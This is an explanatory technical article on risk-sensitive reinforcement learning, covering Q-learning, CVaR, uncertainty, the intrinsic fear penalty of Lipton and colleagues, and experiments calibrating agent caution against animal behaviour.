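# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and human oversight: how to make agents cautious when the stakes are high

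## How a reinforcement learner weighs danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. The standard version aims for the highest average reward. This is a poor target where serious harm is possible, because the average can be high even if one attempt in a hundred ends in disaster. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives rare bad outcomes more weight, and a related line of work leaves the dangerous decisions to a person. Some of the methods use the word "fear" for a computed estimate of coming danger, without implying that the system feels anything.

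### Basic terms and Q-learning

The learning system is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (for a self-driving car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it), chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's rule for turning states into actions is its policy. One run from start to finish, such as a single drive, is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

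G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it is delayed. In the survey's example, γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner. Discounting shrinks distant harm as well. At the same γ, a loss of 500 a hundred steps ahead counts as a loss of about 183 now.

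Many agents learn through Q-values. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the average return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. With accurate Q-values the policy is simple: pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

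Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate of the return and the old one, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. If the old estimate is 0, α is 0.1, and the action earns 20 and ends the episode, the updated estimate is 2. A second identical result raises it to 3.8, and further repeats move it closer to 20. The agent also has to explore, usually by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time, or it would never learn about actions that looked poor at first.

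A loss lowers the value of the action that led straight to it, but because the formula takes the maximum over actions, the state just before the loss keeps a high value as long as one safe action remains there. A standard classroom exercise puts an agent on a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and makes it choose at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, along the edge, and the random moves sometimes send the agent over. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random moves, and learns a longer path away from the edge. The squares along the edge are danger states, meaning that they are only a few steps from a catastrophe, an outcome the designers want the agent never or almost never to reach.

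### Two routes

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between two routes. Route A always gives a reward of 10. Route B gives 20 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. B's average reward is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500 = 14.8, which is higher than 10, so an agent that maximises average return takes B. Over a thousand episodes it collects about 14,800 instead of 10,000, but it also has about ten disasters, each with a reward of −500.

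The learning has worked correctly here. B would lose its lead only if disaster happened more than about 1.9 percent of the time, or carried a penalty of more than 980. The same thing can happen on real roads, where other drivers are unpredictable. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) warns that a driving policy with a high expected return may still leave a non-negligible probability of unsafe outcomes.

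A Q-learning agent can look cautious for a while after a crash. If its estimate for B is 14.8 and α is 0.1, one disaster lowers the estimate to about −37, and the agent ranks Route A first. Random exploration will eventually produce seventeen good trips on B, which raise the estimate back above 10. The apparent caution comes from noise in the estimate, not a preference for safety. If the learning rate shrinks over time, as the convergence proofs require when outcomes are random, the estimate settles near 14.8 and the agent comes to prefer B.

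Shen, Tobia and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2014), call an agent risk-neutral if it always picks the highest expected reward. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average in exchange for more certainty, like an investor who chooses a bank account with a low guaranteed rate over a stock that might soar or crash. Economists count both attitudes as rational. Skalse and Abate observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. To them, $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. Economists model this with a utility curve that flattens as the payoff grows.

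### Averaging the worst outcomes

Another way to measure caution is to set the good outcomes aside and average the bad ones. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst given share of outcomes; people in finance also know it as expected shortfall. Take the worst 5 percent of Route B. The disaster fills 1 percentage point of the 5, and outcomes of 20 fill the other 4:

CVaR = (0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 20) / 0.05 = −84

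Route A pays 10 whatever happens, so its CVaR is 10, and the ranking flips.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 14.8 |
| Value at risk, 5 percent | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR, 5 percent | 10 | −84 |
| Worst outcome | 10 | −500 |

Plain value at risk, in the second row, is the return at the edge of the worst 5 percent of outcomes. For Route B that return is 20, because the disaster accounts for only a fifth of the worst 5 percent. An agent that ranked routes by value at risk would therefore choose B even more readily than a risk-neutral agent would. CVaR avoids this because it averages all the returns in the worst 5 percent, including the disaster.

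*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the ordinary average under the most pessimistic reweighting of the probabilities, with a cap on how far any probability may grow. For the worst 5 percent, the cap is a factor of 20. Raising the chance of disaster on Route B from 1 to 20 percent gives an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 500 = −84, the same as before. Choosing between these routes by 5 percent CVaR therefore amounts to choosing the one with the higher average if the disaster were twenty times as likely.

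Designers choose the share. At 100 percent, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the single worst outcome. For these two routes, any share below 52 percent favours A, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 5 percent. In other problems, the choice may matter more.

In practice the agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to estimate CVaR from results. Löhr and colleagues suggest sorting the results and averaging the worst ones, which for 100 trips and a share of 5 percent means the worst five. The estimate is −84 if one of the hundred trips on Route B ends in disaster, and −188 if two do. About 37 percent of all runs of a hundred trips on Route B contain no disaster, in which case the estimate is 20 and B looks better than A by every measure in the table.

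### Chance, ignorance and missing rewards

Such a lucky run shows two problems, both of which are called risk. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, traces the risk in returns either to randomness in the process or to incomplete knowledge of the environment. A reward function that leaves out something people care about is a separate problem, and it can do harm even when the returns do not vary.

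An agent that knew every probability exactly would still face a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster on Route B. Researchers call this remaining chance aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, explains that more samples of the same kind do not reduce it. New kinds of measurement sometimes do. If the disasters on Route B come from ice on a bridge, a thermometer makes them partly predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that the line between chance and ignorance depends on the model, because noise in a coarse model can be predictable structure in a richer one.

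Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. Löhr and colleagues built a small driving task that separates it from chance. A car has to reach a target cell on a grid. The short route crosses three hazard cells and earns more reward on average than the long, safe detour, but the car crashes in about 27 percent of drives on it. The agents planned from a fixed set of records, with many observations of the ordinary cells and few of the hazard cells. An agent that maximised average reward always took the short route. An agent that optimised CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, also took it as long as the records held no crash, because it then estimated the crash probability as zero. Another agent considered the full range of crash probabilities that the records left plausible (a "credal set"), planned for the worst of them, and never crashed, however few observations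 it had.

That result is strong evidence that a risk-averse objective does not protect against a danger missing from the data. It is less informative about the remedy's drawbacks, because every poorly observed cell in the task was dangerous. The experiment therefore could not measure over-caution, meaning the habit of avoiding unfamiliar but harmless places.

More data reduces a learner's uncertainty only if it comes from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden coin shows heads or tails. All the training data comes from one region, where the labels are unrelated coin flips, but the learner must predict the label in a second region, where it always matches the hidden coin. After a million more observations from the first region, the learner's prediction is still a fifty-fifty guess, whereas one observation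 from the second would settle the answer. In a noisier version where a small fraction of the data comes from the second region, say one observation in ten thousand, the learner needs thousands of observations before its uncertainty falls much.

An agent that always drives Route A is in this position, since it collects more data without learning more about Route B. To learn B's crash rate by trial and error, it would have to drive B, probably hundreds of times, and accept the crashes. Young also casts doubt on a popular way to measure uncertainty, which is to train several networks separately and see how much they disagree. Under some kinds of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change.

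More experience of the same environment does not teach an agent to avoid harms that its reward omits. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, logs adverse events but does not count them in the reward, as Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues note in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022). An agent trained on that reward alone gets better at earning it but has no reason to avoid the events. CVaR does not help either, because the worst 5 percent of returns are calculated from the same reward. Someone has to supply the missing information by rewriting the reward or stepping in.

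### Where designers can add caution

Designers can change the reward signal, the objective, or who acts.

Changing the reward signal means giving larger penalties for bad outcomes, or for states close to them, while the agent still maximises its average reward. Raising the penalty for the disaster on Route B from 500 to 1,000 lowers that route's average to 9.8, so the agent switches to Route A. A learned fear penalty for danger states also changes the reward signal.

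Changing the objective keeps the same rewards but replaces the average return with another summary of the returns, such as CVaR. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the reward function instead cannot always achieve the same effect. They show that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of scale. No ordinary reward function can therefore turn the return into one of the standard risk-averse utility curves. The intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, whereas an ordinary reward can always be maximised by some policy that depends only on the current state.

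The theorem does not hold where paths branch and never rejoin, which is why changing one number was enough for the two routes. Even then, the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the new reward may fail in a different one. A designer can also write a reward that makes a policy optimal whenever they already know exactly which policy they want, with one fixed action for each state. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

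Designers can also change the objective by adding a cost limit, so that the agent maximises reward while keeping its average cost under a ceiling. Markowitz and colleagues combine this approach with risk-sensitive objectives. Because the ceiling applies to an average, an agent whose disaster rate is capped at 0.5 percent can still take Route B on half of its trips.

Finally, designers can leave the agent's rewards and objective as they are and change who makes the decision. A human overseer can block Route B before the agent takes it, or the agent can escalate, meaning it passes the choice to the overseer. The overseer may know about the ice on the bridge even when neither the records nor the reward function reflects it. But that knowledge helps only if the overseer is watching, or the agent asks, before the car reaches the bridge.

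## A learned penalty for states near catastrophe

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016, last revised 2018) aims to keep neural-network agents from forgetting how to avoid disasters. In its method, called intrinsic fear, the agent learns from its own disasters which states tend to come shortly before one, and receives a penalty for entering them. The designer therefore doesn't need to know beforehand which states are dangerous. "Intrinsic" means that the penalty comes from a second model inside the learning system and not from the environment.

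### How a network forgets a disaster

In a small problem such as the cliff exercise, a Q-learning agent can keep its estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each state. A state's entries change only when the agent visits that state, so the low value of a step over the edge stays low. There are far too many possible camera images to list in a table. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates each action's Q-value from the state. All states share the network's weights, so a correction for one state also shifts the estimates for others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls this side effect churn and links it to forgetting.

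A DQN usually trains on random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. Once the agent has learned to avoid crashes, it collects only safe experience, and if the buffer keeps only recent steps, the crashes eventually drop out. Keeping every step only slows this process, because crashes still become a smaller share of the buffer. If an agent crashes 100 times and then drives safely for ten million steps, crashes make up about one stored step in 100,000, and a training batch of 32 includes one about every 3,000 updates. Between those updates, thousands of corrections for safe states can push the value estimates for states near a crash back up. The agent then drifts towards the danger, crashes, relearns and repeats the cycle. Lipton and colleagues named this cycle after Sisyphus, who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

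They built a game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem in its simplest form. A player stands on a hillside at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. A player who passes 1 falls off, and the episode ends. A good policy is simply to go right below a certain height and left above it. A DQN soon finds such a policy, but with more training it starts going right everywhere, and the player falls. Nearly all of its recent experience fits the pattern that further right is better, and few falls remain in the data to correct that pattern at the edge.

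Lipton and colleagues also tested a network version of Sarsa, the algorithm that stayed away from the cliff, to check whether Q-learning's update rule was the real cause. Switching to Sarsa did not solve the problem.

Newer algorithms still forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks one after another. Two of the three algorithms got worse at earlier tasks after each switch. The third, which learns from a replay buffer, kept its performance only while the buffer held enough samples of those tasks.

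An agent's adherence to safety rules can fade in the same way. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. One algorithm they used, constrained policy optimisation, limits average cost, which here meant how far the mug tilted. The rule about the mug never changed, but violations jumped when the task switched from the faucet to the button, and again the second time the agent faced the button task.

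### Why a larger penalty is not enough

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why raising the penalty for a crash fails when accidents are very rare. An accident with probability p and penalty r lowers the average return by only p × r. If p is one in a billion, a penalty of a million lowers the average by 0.001. Lowering it by 1 takes a penalty of a billion, and the agent still needs about a billion episodes, on average, to see a single accident. The variance of the return is then also about a billion (p × r²), so the agent can hardly tell from its samples which changes to the policy are improvements. The paper instead proposes imposing hard limits outside the learning system.

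Moderate penalties can work when danger is close and the environment is predictable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a world without chance in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Some states are not yet unsafe but make a violation unavoidable, like a car that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop. If the violation always follows within H steps, an optimal policy avoids all of these states as long as

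C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. The agent can collect the highest reward for at most H steps before the penalty starts, so the penalty only has to outweigh that head start. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and H at 10, C has to exceed only about 0.11. At 100 steps it has to exceed 1.73.

The formula assumes that the agent already has correct Q-values. A DQN has to learn them and then keep them, and a larger penalty does not help it do either. Once the agent stops crashing, it stops receiving the penalty, whatever its size.

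The size of the penalty also has to suit the task. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give an example of an agent that loses 1 point of reward for every step and starts next to an unsafe state, some way from the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only 1, the best policy is to walk straight into it, because that ends the episode and stops the losses. They tried penalties from 0 to 5 on a grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties left the agent unsafe, and large ones slowed its learning. They also derive the smallest penalty that is always enough. It is the range of ordinary rewards, multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of an episode and divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, so it has to be larger when the agent has less control.

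### The fear model

Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the fear model, alongside the DQN. It takes in a state and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which they describe as the probability that the state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The designer has to supply a catastrophe detector, a function that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened, but doesn't have to list the danger states.

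The fear model's training examples come from the agent's own episodes. Suppose the fear radius is 5 and an episode ends in catastrophe after 30 steps. The last 5 states before the catastrophe go into a danger buffer, and the 25 before them go into a safe buffer. If the episode is shorter than the fear radius, all its states go into the danger buffer. After every environment step, the DQN and the fear model each get one update. Half of the fear model's batch comes from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.

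This half-and-half sampling protects against forgetting. Even if the agent has not crashed for a million steps, half of every batch still consists of states that came just before a crash. Lipton and colleagues also tried methods such as replaying more crashes to the DQN itself, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN.

The fear score enters the DQN's learning target, the number towards which each update moves the old estimate:

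target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here F(s′) is the fear score of the next state, and λ, the fear factor, is the amount subtracted from the target when that score is 1. The printed target omits the discount factor γ, which should multiply the maximum. This is probably a mistake, because the paper's formula for ordinary deep Q-learning includes γ, and without it the Q-values in Adventure Seeker would grow without limit for an agent that never fell. With γ included and set to 0.99, suppose the reward is 0.9, the best next Q-value is 50 and the fear score is 0.8. The ordinary target is 50.4. A fear factor of 40 subtracts 32, which leaves 18.4. When the episode ends, there is no next value to add, and the target is r − λ.

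Because the penalty acts like a reward, it also lowers the value of states that lead into the danger zone. The agent can therefore learn to turn away before the fear score rises.

The fear factor starts at zero and grows steadily to its full value, because early fear scores are unreliable. At the start of training on Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, every episode lasts fewer than 20 steps, so a fear radius of 20 marks every state as dangerous. Training breaks down if the penalty is already at full strength then. Lipton and colleagues phased the penalty in over a million steps on Cart-Pole and over 1,000 on Adventure Seeker. The paper's pseudocode applies the gradual increase only to the last step of an episode, although its text describes the increase for the fear factor as a whole.

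The fear radius must be large enough to include states from which the agent can still avoid the catastrophe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, that is 40 steps, and a fear radius of 5 steps would cover only the last half second before a crash.

Lipton and colleagues saw this on Cart-Pole, where they began with a shorter radius. In the failed runs, the fear score rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. In the better runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which separated mild danger from immediate danger. They then widened the radius to 20 so that some states would appear in both buffers and get intermediate scores. A later variant, in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), applies the penalty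 only when the classifier's score passes a threshold.

### Fear on the two routes

Route A always gives a reward of 10. Route B gives 20 on 99 trips out of 100 and −500 on the other, for an average of 14.8. An agent that maximizes average reward will switch from B to A if each disaster carries an extra penalty of more than 480.

Intrinsic fear, however, also penalizes the agent for entering a danger state on trips that end well. If the fear model gave Route B its true disaster probability, 0.01, the average penalty would be 0.01λ, and the fear factor λ would again have to exceed 480. But the model trains on equal numbers of samples from the danger and safe buffers, which raises Route B's score. Suppose the agent has driven both routes equally often and its uneventful trips fill the safe buffer. Route B then accounts for all of the danger buffer and about half of the safe one. A classifier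 that fits these samples perfectly gives Route B a score of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, so a fear factor of just over 7 is enough to change the agent's choice.

The score would be almost the same if disaster struck once in a million trips, as long as the danger buffer held one example. Route B would then average almost exactly 20, twice as much as Route A, but any fear factor above about 15 would still make the agent avoid it. The sampling that keeps the agent from forgetting a disaster also discards most of the information about how rare it was, so the fear factor is hard to interpret as a measure of how bad a catastrophe is, and there is a real risk that the agent will be too cautious.

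### What the theorems guarantee

A penalty on danger states might drive the agent away from the best policy altogether. Theorem 1 limits this loss. It measures return as an average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ε be the probability that the best policy under the original reward visits danger states. A policy that is optimal with the fear penalty then satisfies

return with fear ≥ best possible return − λε

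where both returns count only the original reward. The proof is short:

1. Run the original best policy in the environment with fear. It pays at most λ when it is in the danger zone, and it is there with probability at most ε, so its penalised return is at least the best possible return minus λε.
2. The policy that is optimal with fear does at least as well by the penalised measure, since it is the best there is by that measure.
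3. Take the penalty away. The policy's return can only rise, so its original return is also at least the best possible return minus λε.

If the best policy never enters the danger zone, ε is 0 and the fear penalty does not reduce the agent's return. An early version of the paper proved only this case.

Large fear factors make the bound useless. Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 per step and visits danger states 1 percent of the time. With a fear factor of 0.5, the guaranteed return is 0.795. With 40 it is 0.4, and with 100 it is −0.2. Returns on this scale can't be below zero, so any policy would meet the last guarantee. The agent may still do well in that case, but the theorem gives no information about its return.

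Adventure Seeker probably falls in that range. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rough calculation suggests that the player's best height is about 0.95, five moves from the edge. With a fear radius of 5, the best policy may spend much of its time in or near the danger zone, and at the game's fear factor of 40, the bound guarantees nothing once that share reaches 2.5 percent. The agents with fear did well in this game anyway, so their success needs another explanation. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes, and its guarantee is strongest when λ is 0 and the agent has no fear.

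Theorem 1 assumes a correct fear model, while Theorem 2 allows for errors in a learned one. Under Theorem 2, the loss from using an imperfect classifier shrinks as the number of labelled states grows. It increases with the fear factor, the variety of patterns the classifier could fit, and how far ahead the agent plans. Planning over a shorter horizon limits the damage from a poor classifier, but the agent then ignores some later rewards.

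The constants in the error bound are too large for practical use. The proof bounds the classifier's average error by 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ)) / N, where N is the number of labelled states, V (the VC dimension) measures the variety of patterns the classifier can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Even with V at only 100 and δ at 5 percent, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 3.3 million labelled states. The bound also assumes that the training states have the same distribution as the states the agent meets, but the algorithm deliberately overrepresents dangerous states. Each time the agent's policy changes, the agent meets a different mix of states from the one used to train the classifier, and the paper's appendix adds another error term for that change.

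### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues compared ordinary DQNs with otherwise identical ones with a fear model. They averaged results over five runs for the two small problems and three runs for the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway.

| Game | Catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 | No falls after the first 14 attempts |
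| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the track | 20 | Far fewer catastrophes |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 | Higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 | Clearly higher reward |
| Freeway | Losing a life | 5 | Learned to score; the DQN scored nothing |

The two small problems give the best evidence that the method prevents repeated disasters. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling, whereas the ordinary DQN kept returning to the edge. On Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Even with the shorter fear radius, some agents with a fear model had a few hundred and balanced the pole for millions of steps.

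The Atari results mostly show faster learning. In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it gets across a road. The ordinary DQN never got across by random exploration in a few thousand episodes, so it had no reward to learn from. The fear penalty gave the agent a signal every time a car hit the chicken, which was enough for it to start learning.

In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for air, the fear model raised the score without making the agent safer. The agents seem to have lost fewer lives early in training and then moved to a style of play that sacrificed lives to score points. The fear factor in this game was 0.5, so a danger state reduced the reward by at most 0.5 per step. An agent that maximises its average reward will accept that penalty whenever the points are worth more, so a penalty of this kind discourages danger but does not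 rule it out.

Coursey and colleagues measured the same trade-off with a simpler penalty, in a method called Safe EWC. It subtracts five times the current safety cost from the reward and also resists changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In one test, a simulated running robot had to stay under a speed limit while it lost and regained legs. Safe EWC had 393 total violations, compared with 7,368 for a standard algorithm that ignored the limit, but its final reward was about a fifth lower. The loss in performance was much larger in the coffee mug tasks. Safe EWC avoided the jumps in violations at task changes, but it completed only 14 percent of tasks, compared with 85 percent for the algorithm that forgot about the mug.

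Violations rose to 6,423 when Coursey and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the network's loss function. All the figures for that version exactly match those of an agent with no safety penalty, as we would expect if the added term did not depend on the network's weights and so could not change them. Intrinsic fear instead puts its penalty in the learning target, where it directly lowers the values of actions.

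### When the assumptions fail

An agent trained with intrinsic fear must experience catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them, so the method reduces repeats but does not protect against the first disaster of a new kind. Fourteen falls do no harm in a game, but even one crash may be too many for a car. Löhr and colleagues' driving agents had the same weakness when they optimised CVaR on records that contained no crashes.

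Thomas and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a model of the environment. An engineer specifies which states count as violations, and the agent uses the model to simulate ten steps ahead, receiving a heavy penalty for simulated violations. On simulated robots, the method caused fewer real violations than several methods without such a model, but it began by collecting data with random actions, so it could not prevent the earliest falls. Alternatively, a person can block dangerous actions while the agent learns.

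Someone also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. An Atari game signals every lost life, but a self-driving car has no such signal for near misses or injuries that appear later. Missing labels slow learning, and they can also make it wrong. If the detector overlooks a catastrophe, the states before it can end up in the safe buffer, which trains the fear model to rate them as harmless. Labels also depend on the agent's skill at the time. If the agent loses control at moderate speed, that speed is labeled dangerous even though a better driver would have been fine, and the labeled states can stay in the danger buffer long after the agent has improved.

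The most restrictive assumption is that the best policy rarely goes near danger. This suits a warehouse robot that can keep well away from people, but not a parking car, which has to pass close to other cars. In Lipton and colleagues' example of a robot barber, reward rises as the blade gets closer to the skin, but moving it slightly past the point of a perfect shave is catastrophic. A wide fear radius would leave the customer unshaven, and a narrow one might warn the robot too late. Lipton and colleagues also concede that the method may fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. Every state is then dangerous, so the fear score cannot guide the agent towards a safer one.

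## How strong an agent's fear should be

An agent runs into danger if its fear signal is too weak and stops doing its job if the signal is too strong. Over-caution is easy to miss because an agent that never starts its task has no accidents. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, describe a general trade-off between safety and efficiency. They cite results showing that stricter cost limits slow down reward learning and that more risk-sensitive agents need more experience to learn. Animals face the same trade-off when they forage near predators, and several research groups have drawn on animal learning to decide how strong an agent's fear should be.

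### Fear learned from examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to make an agent fear a danger it had never experienced. In their test environment, Sidewalk, the agent has to walk along the pavement of a simulated street to reach a goal. If it steps into the road, it dies and the episode ends, but it receives no penalty. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it almost always earns zero, whether it dies or wanders about, and it can't learn about the road from the reward.

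The fear comes from recorded examples, which play the part of a parent's warnings. In 38 of them an agent walks into danger within three actions, and in another 38 it moves in other directions. A memory-augmented neural network, which can store examples and look them up later, uses them as follows:

1. It converts the agent's three most recent camera images into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. It compares this vector with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
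3. It turns the similarities into a probability that the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour.
4. If the probability is above a set threshold, the agent receives a penalty.

At a threshold of 0.25, a loose resemblance to the danger examples is enough to trigger the penalty. At 0.95, the agent has to copy them almost exactly. Sanchez and colleagues averaged the results over five runs of 1,000 episodes, each with a limit of 150 steps:

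| Setting | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear based on a single image | 61 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

The single-image design did worst because it gave a small penalty at every step. The agent could limit its losses by ending the episode quickly, so the badly calibrated fear drove it into the road. The design came from *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and Heard, 2024), which trained the memory network in an empty room and tested it in rooms with lava or moving obstacles. Some networks that classified every training example correctly failed to make the agent avoid hazards in the new rooms, because they had learned features specific to the empty one. Less accurate networks often transferred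 better, so a designer can't tell from training accuracy how widely the fear will generalize.

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which, on one theory, people attach fear to irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. They expected the lowest threshold to keep the agent alive longest. The averages were highest at 0.60 instead, but the difference between the two is small enough to be noise. The agents hardly ever completed the task, on which methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77. A long episode therefore mainly means that the agent stayed out of the road, which it could do by turning on the spot. The experiment shows that a few dozen examples can produce avoidance, but not that any of these thresholds produces a useful amount.

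### Comparing agents with mice

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) used real mice as the standard for a reinforcement learning agent. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water, while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. The agent navigated a simulated copy of the arena, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air. It used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and plans ahead with it.

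The agent reached the goal uncaught almost as often as the mice, in about 80 percent of runs compared with 86 percent. But the mice kept to the walls, paused at the entrance and visited 77 percent of the arena, whereas the agent went almost straight to the goal and visited 21 percent.

Han and colleagues first changed the agent's replay buffer so that bad experiences made up a fixed share of each training batch. Of the shares they tried, 50 percent worked best, but the runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so this result mostly concerns early learning. On the two routes from earlier, such a buffer would put a loss of 500 in at least half of the Route B samples. The agent would value the route at −240 or less, although its true average is 14.8.

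They also multiplied the penalty in bad experiences by 200. If every run ended in either the goal or one puff, the original penalty would make a route worth trying whenever the risk of capture was below 50 percent. With the larger penalty, the risk would have to be below about 0.5 percent. Smaller multipliers changed the agent's behaviour little, and larger ones slowed training. With the multiplier of 200, the agent took more varied paths and followed walls more often, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

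To produce waiting, Han and colleagues added a penalty to the learning target:

target = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − w × variance of Q(s′, a) over all actions a ]

Here a′ is the action the agent's policy would choose, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The variance is large when some actions are much better than others, as when the predator comes into view. An earlier method that penalised every surprising event did not make the agent wait, perhaps because it also discouraged moves from danger to safety.

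| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting at the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with places the mice visited | | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The waiting and the longer runs are better evidence of caution than the overlap figure, which measures only whether the mice and the agent visited the same places. An agent that wandered everywhere would also score well on overlap, since the mice covered most of the arena.

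However, the new penalty discourages situations where the choice of action matters a lot, whether or not they are dangerous, so it does not measure risk. At the fork between the two routes, the values are 10 and 14.8, which gives a variance of 5.76. The variance would be the same if Route B always returned 14.8, with no disasters.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a higher penalty weight can make the agent overly cautious and a lower one can make it reckless. An agent's resemblance to mice doesn't show that its penalty weight is right. The modified agent's runs take twice as long as the standard agent's, and mice evolved their habits where capture meant death, whereas capture in the experiment meant only a puff of air.

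### How avoidance sustains itself

Some avoidance is the best plan for an agent with extreme preferences. Gagne and Dayan proposed this as an explanation for anxious behaviour in people in *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning* (2020). They developed it in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022), using CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes, as the objective. Avoidance is the policy that scores best on this objective, and worry corresponds to the planning an agent does between decisions, when it replays past experience to improve its choices. Since only bad outcomes count towards the objective, this planning tends to return to rare disasters.

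In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) simulate an agent that crosses a grid with a lava pit along the bottom row and whose moves sometimes go astray. The agent takes a longer detour when it considers a smaller share of outcomes. The detour also depends on whether the agent applies CVaR once, to the total return from the start, or again at every step, to the value of what follows. With the repeated version, which Gagne and Dayan call nested CVaR, the agent goes straight up to the top row before it turns towards the goal.

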